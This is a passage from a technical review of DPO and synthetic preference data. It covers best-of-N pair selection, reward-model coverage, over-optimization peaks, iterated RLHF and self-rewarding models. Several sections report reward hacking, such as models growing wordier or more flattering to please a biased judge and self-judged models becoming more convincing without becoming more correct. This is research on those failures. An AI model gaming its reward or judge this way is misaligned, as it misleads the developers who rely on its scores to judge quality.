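The curve peaks near 20 candidates and then falls, which looks like over-optimization. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so the small rise from 5 to 20 could be chance. The later fall is less likely to be. Without the length adjustment, the win rate dropped from 47.9 per cent with 5 candidates to 42.0 with 400, a difference of a little over two standard errors. But Xiao and colleagues did not report whether the trained models' ArmoRM scores kept rising, so less effective training could also explain the fall.

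To find out which responses make the best pairs, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They took the responses closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest and lowest, and trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ did best in most cases. The next table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 candidates.

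| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | not applicable |

Replacing the lowest-scoring of 400 responses with one at μ − 2σ, while keeping the highest-scoring as the chosen response, raised the win rate by 7 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the rejected responses. The chosen responses did no visible harm, despite 5.0 nats of selection, but the language model that grades AlpacaEval may overrate some of the same responses as ArmoRM.

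Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. With normally distributed scores, the gap between the highest and lowest grows from 2.3 standard deviations with 5 candidates to 5.9 with 400. They argue that such a wide gap saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn from. But the loss depends on the trained model's implicit reward, not on ArmoRM's scores, so their argument is missing a step. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that, in a similar procedure, every pair has the same weight at the first update, however wide the judge's gap.

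The loss could still saturate soon afterwards if the worst responses are easy to recognize. The lowest-scoring of 400 responses may be an unusual failure, such as an answer that breaks off or repeats itself, and a model can learn to avoid those without learning much about ordinary mistakes. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss, much like the easily separated pairs in the "More is Less" experiment.

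The recommended rule is to take the rejected response from around μ − 2σ and the chosen one from the top. For small samples, Xiao and colleagues approximate this by rejecting the lowest of 5 random responses and choosing the highest of all N. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 averages about μ − 1.2σ, so the approximation is rough, but the table shows little difference between rejecting at μ − σ and at μ − 2σ.

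With this rule, all four models improved as N grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. The gains were modest for the amount of sampling. Going from 5 candidates to 400 with a rejected response at μ − 2σ raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 45.2 to 49.1 per cent. An earlier team had reached 48.2 per cent with the same starting model and only 5 candidates.

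### What best-of-N pairs teach

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that the judge ranks below a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by about N·u^(N−1). If the rejected response is a separate random draw, the learned reward is the logarithm of this factor, which apart from a constant is

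(N − 1) · log u

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N, the reward is

(N − 1) · log(u/(1 − u))

In both cases, N multiplies every difference in reward without changing the order of the responses, so the reward model learns the judge's ranking whether N is 2 or 400.

Putting the first reward into DPO's exact solution shows what the steeper reward does to a language model:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · u^((N−1)/β)

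The exact solution is the distribution that best-of-M sampling would produce, with M = 1 + (N − 1)/β. At β = 0.1, pairs built from 8 candidates give M = 71, which raises the KL divergence from 1.2 nats in the data to 3.3 nats in the trained model. With 400 candidates, M is 3,991 and the trained model's divergence is 7.3 nats. Drawing more candidates is therefore equivalent to weakening the KL penalty, and going from 8 to 400 has the same effect as dividing β by 57. This equivalence holds for the exact solution, and real training usually stops before reaching it.

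In practice, both responses come from the same set of candidates, so the chosen response always outranks the rejected one, and the loss can keep falling as the rewards grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the rewards are bounded, the learned reward differences approach those given by the formulas above as N increases.

A steeper reward makes estimation errors less likely to reverse the order of two responses, but it comes with a dataset that covers fewer kinds of comparison. At N = 8, 57 per cent of chosen responses come from the top tenth of the judge's ranking. At N = 64, 99.9 per cent do, and nearly all rejected responses come from the bottom tenth. The data then contains hardly any comparisons between two good responses, the comparisons a reward model has to get right once optimization has made most responses good.

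Pukdee and colleagues combined the two effects in a bound on the reward model's accuracy. For a fixed number of pairs, the error term is proportional to

1/(N² · λ)

where λ measures how well the pairs cover the comparisons in the test. The factor N² reflects the steeper reward. But λ can shrink exponentially as N grows, so the loss of coverage eventually outweighs the benefit. They conclude that a large N is useful when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful.

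On artificial data, the best number of candidates per prompt (N) fell as the number of pairs rose. With 131,072 pairs, a reward model trained at N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained at N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N improved accuracy when there were few pairs. That advantage disappeared with many pairs, but a smaller N was never more accurate. Training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at N = 16 and required half as many responses.

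The quality of the candidates also mattered. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses to the pool raised accuracy, while adding more high-scoring responses lowered it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the learned difference between two responses grows with the share of candidates ranked between them, so a pool with many mediocre responses helps separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

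This analysis assumes that the judge is always right, so the loss of coverage adds to any harm from judge errors. That loss may also help explain why extreme pairs worked for Pace and colleagues at N = 64 but not for Xiao and colleagues at N = 60. Half of the training data in the *West-of-N* experiments was ordinary human-labelled pairs, which would have supplied the missing comparisons. But the two experiments also trained different kinds of model, and no one has tested this explanation.

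### A search for reward hacking

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether this kind of selection leads to reward hacking. They drew 16 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the best one replaced the dataset's chosen response if it scored higher than the original. After training with DPO, they repeated the process with 16 new responses per prompt from the trained model. They compared both trained models with one trained on the original pairs.

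| Test | Original pairs | One round of selection | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.5% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that the scores showed "no consistent evidence of reward hacking", but all four scores were lower after two rounds than with the original pairs. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so its drop of 7.6 points is nearly three standard errors. The drops do not prove reward hacking, because DPO can weaken a model's skills without exploiting a reward model, and the two-round model had also trained for longer.

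Benchmarks like these can reveal severe damage. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with DPO against a deliberately weak judge. Some won more than 90 per cent of comparisons under that judge while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Training against stronger judges generally did less damage.

However, stable benchmark scores would not have ruled out reward hacking. A model can become wordier, more flattering or more confident in its open-ended answers and still pick the right option on MMLU. Multiple-choice scores also did not show the damage in the *Reward Bias Substitution* experiment.

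Kim and colleagues measured general response quality only by win rate, and they used the same reward model to select the training data and to decide the winners. The two-round model won 58.6 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on the original pairs, but exploiting the reward model would also raise this figure. The experiment used 16 candidates per prompt throughout, so it could not show whether drawing more makes reward hacking worse.

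### Information or optimization pressure

Scoring 400 responses instead of 5 gives a more detailed picture of the judge's ranking, but doesn't show where that ranking is wrong. Extra candidates still help up to a point, because they allow pairs with a wider gap in score, which makes chance errors less likely to decide the label. The rise from 31.9 to 45.2 per cent between 2 and 5 candidates in Xiao and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, as does the failure of random pairs in the *West-of-N* experiment.

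Drawing more candidates may soon stop helping. Tsai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1, 3, 5 or 7 of its own responses per prompt, plus one from GPT-4o, which also scored them all. They kept every pair with a large enough gap in scores, so the number of pairs rose from about 6,700 to 68,800. The length-adjusted win rate stayed between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent, with no trend. GPT-4o's response may have provided a wide enough gap even when the model supplied only one response. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment could have missed small gains. It could also have missed exploitation of GPT-4o's biases, because GPT-4o judged the final comparisons too.

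Beyond roughly 20 candidates, drawing more acts mainly like extra optimization pressure. The labels are already about as accurate as selection can make them, but the chosen responses keep moving towards whatever the judge overrates. Xiao and colleagues showed that extremely low-scoring rejected responses make training worse. In theory, extremely high-scoring chosen responses should also do harm when the judge is biased, but no experiment here measured that harm with an independent gold reward.

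Hou and colleagues' results on mathematics also favour spending a fixed judging budget on more prompts rather than on more candidates per prompt. Scoring 400 responses can produce one pair from a single prompt, or 100 pairs from 100 prompts with four candidates each.

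## How soon quality peaks during DPO training

With a reward model, developers choose the number of labels at one stage and the strength of optimization at the next. DPO combines the two stages, so adding preference pairs usually means optimizing for longer as well:

updates = pairs × epochs / batch size

An update is one adjustment of the model's weights, an epoch is one pass through the dataset, and the batch size is the number of pairs in each update. A developer who doubles the dataset and still trains for one epoch doubles the number of updates. If quality then falls, the cause could be the new pairs or the extra training.

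Extra passes over the same comparisons also have a different effect in DPO, because each one updates the language model itself. Gao and colleagues found that such passes left their reward model about as good as before.

### Experiments that change both at once

*Olmo 3* reports one of the few results on dataset size with synthetic pairs. Its developers trained on increasing numbers of pairs in which the preferred response always came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs lowered the scores or made no difference, and the best number varied by task. *Olmo 3* describes the decline as an effect of further optimization, but the number of pairs had also increased.

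*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) has the same difficulty. The researchers used DPO to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resist misleading arguments, training for one epoch on 20 to 100 per cent of their data. With more data, resistance soon levelled off, while the model accepted fewer and fewer valid corrections. This resembles over-optimization, but the full dataset also required about five times as many updates as the smallest subset.

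*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports DPO runs of one and two epochs on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The second epoch lowered one score from 75.5 to 73.3 and another from 71.2 to 68.4, so extra updates can do harm without any new data. Tests that add new pairs without adding updates are much rarer than tests that change only the training length.

### Quality within a single epoch

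In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tracked quality over a single epoch. They used 92,000 human-labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summarization, then trained it with three losses and seven values of β, the KL weight. As the gold measure of quality, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries written by people.

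Loosening the KL constraint raised the summaries' win rates at the end of the epoch up to a point, but loosening it further lowered them. Under loose constraints, most of the largest models peaked after about 25 per cent of the epoch, and their win rates then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested only four intermediate checkpoints per run.

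A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates of 128 pairs each. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 150 updates, so quality peaked soon after it reached its maximum. The other 69,000 pairs were all new to the model, so repetition did not cause the decline. Under loose constraints, the harm from further updates outweighed the benefit of new pairs. Repeating the first 23,000 pairs might have been worse, but the experiment did not test this.

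With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single checkpoint is reliable. The hump is more convincing because it appeared with different losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue.

The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues, d(a − b·log d), fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so these results do not show which of the two DPO follows.

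### Loss, model size and length

The three losses behave differently once the model clearly prefers the chosen response. Let z be the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss | Effect once z passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Keeps pushing z up, more and more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops pushing |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Pulls z back towards 1 |

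IPO ended at a lower KL divergence than the other methods for the same β and was less prone to over-optimization, showing little or none with the largest model. SLiC performed much like DPO, which suggests that it is not enough to stop increasing z once it reaches 1 to prevent over-optimization. The method can also affect how high quality peaks. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a variant called ε-DPO reached a higher best score than ordinary DPO on a dialogue dataset.

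Model size also mattered. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point, performed worse and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization. All three models trained on the same pairs, so dataset size alone does not determine when quality peaks.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its log(π/π₀), the implicit reward divided by β, to see how much the models relied on length. Length predicted it better in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on the simplest features available. If so, a judge's bias towards long answers could affect a model early in training, before it has learned subtler differences in quality.

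A length penalty with the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the win rate at each level of divergence, but quality still peaked and then fell, and the penalty may even have made over-optimization worse.

### Why developers can miss the peak

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the win rate and how often the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly, so this accuracy is a poor guide to when quality peaks. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative.

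Both statistics describe responses in the dataset, whereas the win rate depends on the responses the model now writes. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select the best available checkpoint.

People supplied the labels in the summarization experiment, but DPO computes its loss the same way whoever supplied the labels, so the general pattern should carry over to synthetic pairs. The 25 per cent figure may differ because it depends on the model, the KL weight, the learning rate and the data. Systematic errors in a judge's labels could also lower peak quality.

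Barla and colleagues observed the pattern with synthetic labels when they ran DPO on UltraFeedback with several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. This peak came much later than the quarter-epoch peak in the other experiment, but the two experiments used different models, data and training settings.

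GPT-4 models produced both the labels and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, so any biases they share would have raised the scores. The drop must therefore have another cause, possibly that DPO's loss leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined.

### What the loss leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains two conflicting labels, A over B and B over A. They amount to a tie, so the loss is smallest when A and B have the same implicit reward. This happens whenever the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as before training. If A and B started out equally likely, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimize the loss, but so do (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1). At that limit the model always answers with C, which does not appear in the preference data.

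The same gap exists without conflicting labels. If the only label marks A as better than B, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.009, 0.001, 0.99) have the same loss, because A is nine times as likely as B in both.

DPO's loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset, and β only scales the differences within those pairs, so the KL penalty in DPO's derivation may not prevent a large shift towards C. Reinforcement learning applies the penalty to the model's own samples, so a shift towards C lowers the objective unless the reward model scores C highly.

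During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, so other responses become more likely. This does not always mean that quality is getting worse. In the summarization experiment, quality improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only later.

To see where the probability goes, the researchers trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. With all three losses, the network often gave much of the probability to paths outside that pair. Repeated DPO runs also gave noticeably different results, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

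### How far more pairs can close the gap

Adding pairs cannot close this gap one response at a time. Suppose a developer collects 25 responses to a prompt and compares each with every other. The 300 labels determine at most 24 independent ratios between the responses' probabilities. They do not determine the total probability of the 25 responses, so the probabilities of all other responses also remain undetermined.

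With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, so increasing the number of labelled pairs from a million to a billion still leaves practically all of them uncovered.

The three-response example is misleading in one way, though. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so responses outside the dataset have nearly all the probability even before training starts. What matters is which of them become more likely. That depends on how the network generalizes, because an update that makes one accurate summary more likely tends to make similar ones more likely too.

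More pairs help if they improve this generalization. If many pairs show accurate summaries beating inaccurate ones of every length and style, the model is less likely to rely on length or style. The number of pairs needed then depends on the number of features the model has to tell apart, which is far smaller than the number of possible responses. But the pairs have to include those features. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no direct signal to make excellent responses more likely if the dataset contains nothing like them.

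*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that coverage matters, from reinforcement learning against a reward model. The study sorted responses by whether they contained any token that was out of place given the reward model's training data, then compared each response with one from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the response contained no such token and 58.1 per cent when it did. Responses with such tokens became more common as training went on. The gold model had supplied the training labels, so a biased judge cannot explain the difference.

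### Responses that appear only once

A response that appears in the dataset can still mislead DPO if it appears too rarely. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens. A bad response can win its few comparisons by luck, so that training makes it more likely, or a good response can lose by luck, so that training suppresses something the starting model did well.

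DPO, IPO and several related methods can provably produce a model whose average reward is below the best achievable, and they can also make a model worse when it is already the best possible. The proof of the first result uses an example with three responses, in which the best response makes up more than half of the data. With a probability of at least 10 per cent, the trained model's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any dataset of two or more pairs and any β.

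The 10 per cent matches the product of two probabilities. A response expected to appear once appears exactly once at least 37 per cent of the time, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response that is worse by a full point still wins 27 per cent of comparisons. On this reading, the bad response must become rarer as the dataset grows, because otherwise its labels would average out. If it appears in one pair in a thousand, a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains it about 100 times, and it will almost certainly lose most of those comparisons.

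More pairs therefore protect against any particular rare response. But language has a long tail of unusual phrasings and mistakes, so a larger dataset also contains new ones that appear only once. As the dataset grows, the vulnerability shifts to rarer responses but never disappears.

Synthetic labelling can reduce lucky wins without adding more pairs. If a judge labels the same pair several times, even a response that appears only once is unlikely to win by chance, unless the judge is biased in its favour.

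Rashidinejad and Tian show that these failures can occur close to the starting model, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. Their method favours well-covered responses and gradually reduces the influence of labels that look untrustworthy. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

### Requiring separately trained models to agree

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a policy gives each response with how often that response appears in the data. For a target policy π* and a data distribution π_data, the coefficient for one prompt is

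C = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. If the target policy always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data, C is 10. If it always gives a response that makes up a millionth of the data, C is a million. In the usual guarantees, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to C.

The guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C that any policy could have, because DPO training might favor a rare, bad response as if it were good. The guarantees for a cautious method depend only on the C of the good policy it is meant to match. Earlier cautious variants of DPO required developers to know roughly how the dataset's responses had been generated. Developers don't know this for UltraFeedback, because some of its responses came from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

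Barla and colleagues removed that requirement with a method called PEPO. They split the dataset into separate parts and train one model on each, using a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. When generating text, they base each response's probability on the lowest that any model assigns it. A stray label affects only the model trained on the part containing it, so the other models keep down the probability of the response it wrongly favors. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement among the models does not remove a judge's systematic error.

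The proof applies when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and the method treats each response separately. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. But the bound grows with the number of possible responses, so for language the proof supports the approach but doesn't predict how many pairs are enough.

On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rates rose and then stayed stable. Two models were enough for the 7-billion-parameter versions and three for Llama. More models worsened the results for two of the starting models, because each model was then trained on less data. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons with the Llama starting model, while two earlier cautious methods won 70.7 and 69.7 per cent.

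The comparison with DPO again changes both the amount of data and the number of updates. Barla and colleagues plotted win rates by epoch, but at the same batch size, a model trained on half of the pairs takes half as many updates per epoch. Some of PEPO's stability may therefore come from having fewer updates per epoch. A comparison at equal numbers of updates would show how much the agreement rule adds.

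### Database queries with and without reasoning

The form of the responses can also determine whether more pairs help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to turn questions into SQL, a database query language. They sampled several answers to each question, ran the queries to see which gave the right result, and made each preference pair from a correct answer and an incorrect one.

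DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models when their answers contained only the query, but improved all ten, by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points, when they also wrote out their reasoning. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.8 to 59.0 per cent without reasoning and from 57.4 to 61.9 per cent with it.

The Qwen model trained without reasoning showed clear over-optimization. Its accuracy peaked and then fell, while the average implicit reward of its own answers kept rising. After DPO, 19.6 per cent of its queries failed to run, up from 2.0 per cent. In one failed query, the implicit reward was very high for a wrong token that did not occur in the training data. One would expect this kind of failure when the loss does not constrain unseen responses. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, accuracy and implicit reward rose and levelled off together.

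Liu and colleagues then collected more pairs by sampling more answers per question. The extra pairs brought no improvement when the answers were bare queries. When the answers included reasoning, accuracy kept rising, although the gains slowed as further sampling produced fewer new pairs. The labels came from running the queries, so they were reliable apart from occasional timeouts. Adding well-labeled pairs was therefore not enough to make DPO work on bare queries.

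The researchers credit the reasoning itself, and one test supports them. Even when a model with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote the example solutions, DPO raised accuracy from 40.9 to 59.1 per cent. But in the main comparison, the reasoning models also had more training data before DPO. They trained on 16 solutions per question, about 150,000 examples, while the others trained on 9,428. The DPO datasets were small, at roughly 1,500 to 2,500 pairs, and the researchers went through them eight times, so more pairs meant more updates here as well.

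### Separating new pairs from extra updates

To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the number of unique pairs while keeping the number of updates fixed. The table gives an example with 128 pairs per update. Each cell shows how many unique pairs the model has trained on, with the number of passes through the dataset in brackets.

| Pairs in the dataset | After 40 updates | After 160 updates | After 640 updates |
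|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 5,120 (1) | 5,120 (4) | 5,120 (16) |
| 20,480 | 5,120 (¼) | 20,480 (1) | 20,480 (4) |
| 81,920 | 5,120 (1/16) | 20,480 (¼) | 81,920 (1) |

The usual one-epoch design compares only the three cells marked (1), where pairs and updates increase together. Comparing the cells in the last column shows what new pairs add at a fixed number of updates. Every run should use the same learning rate schedule, since many schedules lower the rate towards the end of training.

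Smaller datasets need more repetition to fill 640 updates, so part of any difference could come from repeated pairs. Researchers could check this with smaller batches, which would allow 640 updates on fewer pairs without repetition but make each update noisier.

The number of prompts also needs to grow with the number of pairs. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), training on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts did not improve sonnet writing, while training on 65 or 97 pairs improved it slightly. The differences were tiny, but the researchers thought that repeating so few prompts had made training unstable.

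Runs with the same number of updates can differ in KL divergence. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on the next update, while a new pair may have a larger effect. A dataset with more unique pairs could therefore move the model further in the same number of updates. Researchers would need to measure the divergence at each checkpoint, repeat the runs with several values of β, and compare datasets at equal divergence as well as at equal numbers of updates.

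The gold measure should again come from people who did not label the pairs, or from tests with checkable answers. If adding unique pairs raises the peak and moves it to a larger divergence, that would point to errors from small samples. If only the judge's ratings keep improving, the judge's errors are the more likely cause. If human and judge ratings both peak after the same number of updates regardless of dataset size, the problem is mainly in the training.

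No published study appears to have varied the number of comparisons and the KL budget separately when training a language model with DPO. Aouad and colleagues did vary them separately, but they used a reward model, which makes this easy.

The closest match comes from traffic simulation. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) trained a million-parameter model to predict how vehicles and pedestrians move. They generated preference pairs automatically by ranking the model's simulations by how closely each matched recorded human behaviour, then trained on the pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. At the same KL divergence, more pairs made the traffic more realistic, but even with more pairs, moving too far from the starting model made it less realistic.

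## Whether fresh labels in each training round help

Most of the experiments so far used pairs collected before optimization began. As training changes the model, its responses become less like those pairs, and the learned reward becomes less reliable. With cheap synthetic labels, a developer can instead pause training periodically, have the judge label the model's latest responses, and update the reward model.

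Researchers call this iterated RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. The current language model writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. The judge decides which response is better.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the new pairs, with or without the older ones.
4. The developer optimizes the language model against this reward model, and the resulting model writes the responses for the next round.

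With DPO, the language model trains on the new pairs directly, so steps 3 and 4 become one.

### Why old pairs stop working

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Let s be a response's length relative to the starting model's average, and suppose its quality is s − s²/8. Quality rises to a peak of 2 at s = 4, then falls.

The starting model's responses mostly have lengths between −2 and 2. In that range the longer of two responses is always better, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimization might then push the length to 6, where quality has dropped to 1.5. Ten times as many pairs from the starting model would not prevent this, because the longer response wins in nearly all of those pairs too.

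When the optimized model produces pairs of responses with lengths of about 5 to 7, the shorter response is better. New labels correct the reward model if the judge picks the shorter response, but they repeat the old error on longer text if the judge always picks the longer one. Old pairs remain useful even with a good judge, because a reward model trained only on the new pairs would learn that shorter is always better.

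### The gain that theory predicts

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve, d(a − b·log d), to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 5, one round yields 2.59 and four rounds yield 4.67. The reward increases because each new reward model puts the language model back on the steep early part of the curve. In a single round, the first quarter of the distance yields 1.17 and the last quarter only 0.32.

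The prediction assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 1.25 (1.6 nats each) end at d = 5, or 25 nats from the start. Gao and colleagues base this on how the divergence grew in their runs. The prediction also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. That requires each new reward model to score the latest responses as accurately as the first one scored the starting model's, and each round to have as much room for improvement as the first.

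Neither can hold indefinitely, because the reward given by the formula at any fixed distance would then grow without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short, but they did not measure how short.

Extra rounds also don't change the a term, so the loss from ordinary noise in the proxy stays the same. The formula doesn't include a judge's systematic error, because the gold model supplied the labels. In the earlier toy model of a biased judge, the gold reward peaks at 10 nats with unlimited labels. If the judge gives the artefact the same weight in every round, each new reward model will be identical to the last, and the peak will stay at 10 nats however many rounds there are.

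### Four rounds with a gold model as the judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds with the gold-and-proxy design. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

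They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward model | Latest only, average reward, lowest reward, or averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; the average and lowest rewards gained most from larger ones |
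| Starting policy | Original model, latest model, or a blend of weights | The original model was the most robust |

Over-optimization decreased with each round, but the improvements became small after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. At high divergence, the distribution of proxy rewards moved away from that of the gold rewards in every round.

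Training on all the data helped most between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell sharply below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth round with all three ways of combining the data.

These results partly separate the effect of newer pairs from the effect of more pairs. With the latest data only, the fourth reward model trained on as many pairs as the first, so its improvement came from newer responses. Keeping all the data quadrupled the number of pairs, and the further gain could come from the larger number or from the mixture of old and new text. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting model, so it doesn't show whether spreading the labels over several rounds works better than collecting them all at the start. The first round may also be a weak baseline, since Gao and colleagues' reward models learned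 little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Runs that started each round from the latest language model did worst. These runs over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to responses losing variety after prolonged optimization. Blending the weights from before and after the previous round gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

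The log k formula assumes that each round continues from the last, and its gains depend on stopping every round while the reward is still rising quickly. Wolf and colleagues let the first round run well past its peak, so their experiment doesn't test the formula. It does show how much harm one overlong round can do if a developer never returns to the original model.

Because the gold model was the judge in every round, the experiment contained no judge error for the fresh labels to repeat.

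### When the model judges itself

A developer can also let the language model label its own responses, so that the judge changes along with the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times, out of 5. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model with DPO, using 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

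The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 per cent before DPO to 15.4 after one round and 20.4 after two. The model also became better at grading, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this training mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

Two rounds are too few to show whether self-grading eventually fails. Another model, Claude 2, also compared checkpoints every 200 steps to decide when to stop, so the loop was not entirely closed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) builds on this loop by training the model's judging ability too. It reports up to 12.3 per cent better agreement with GPT-4 than plain self-rewarding, but GPT-4 may share some of the model's biases.

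In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured drift directly, using school mathematics questions with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning, marked its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. In a five-round version, acceptance levelled off near 90 per cent and accuracy again showed no clear gain.

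DPO itself was not the cause. When Zhou chose the pairs using the known answers instead of the model's verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

The size of this gap depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share A of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share F of the wrong answers and rejects a share M of the right ones, the gap is

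(1 − A)·F − A·M

The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, where A is the model's accuracy. At 20 per cent accuracy the gap can be as large as 80 points, and training produced one of 74. When the models could reason before answering, 76 to 88 per cent of their answers were correct before training, and the gap reached only 9 to 13 points. Self-labelling is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often the ones a developer most wants to improve.

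Judges from other companies had much of the same weakness. After training, a Llama model accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 48, and a Gemma model accepted 92 per cent, up from 76. When judges from three model families had to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent, up from 44 before training.

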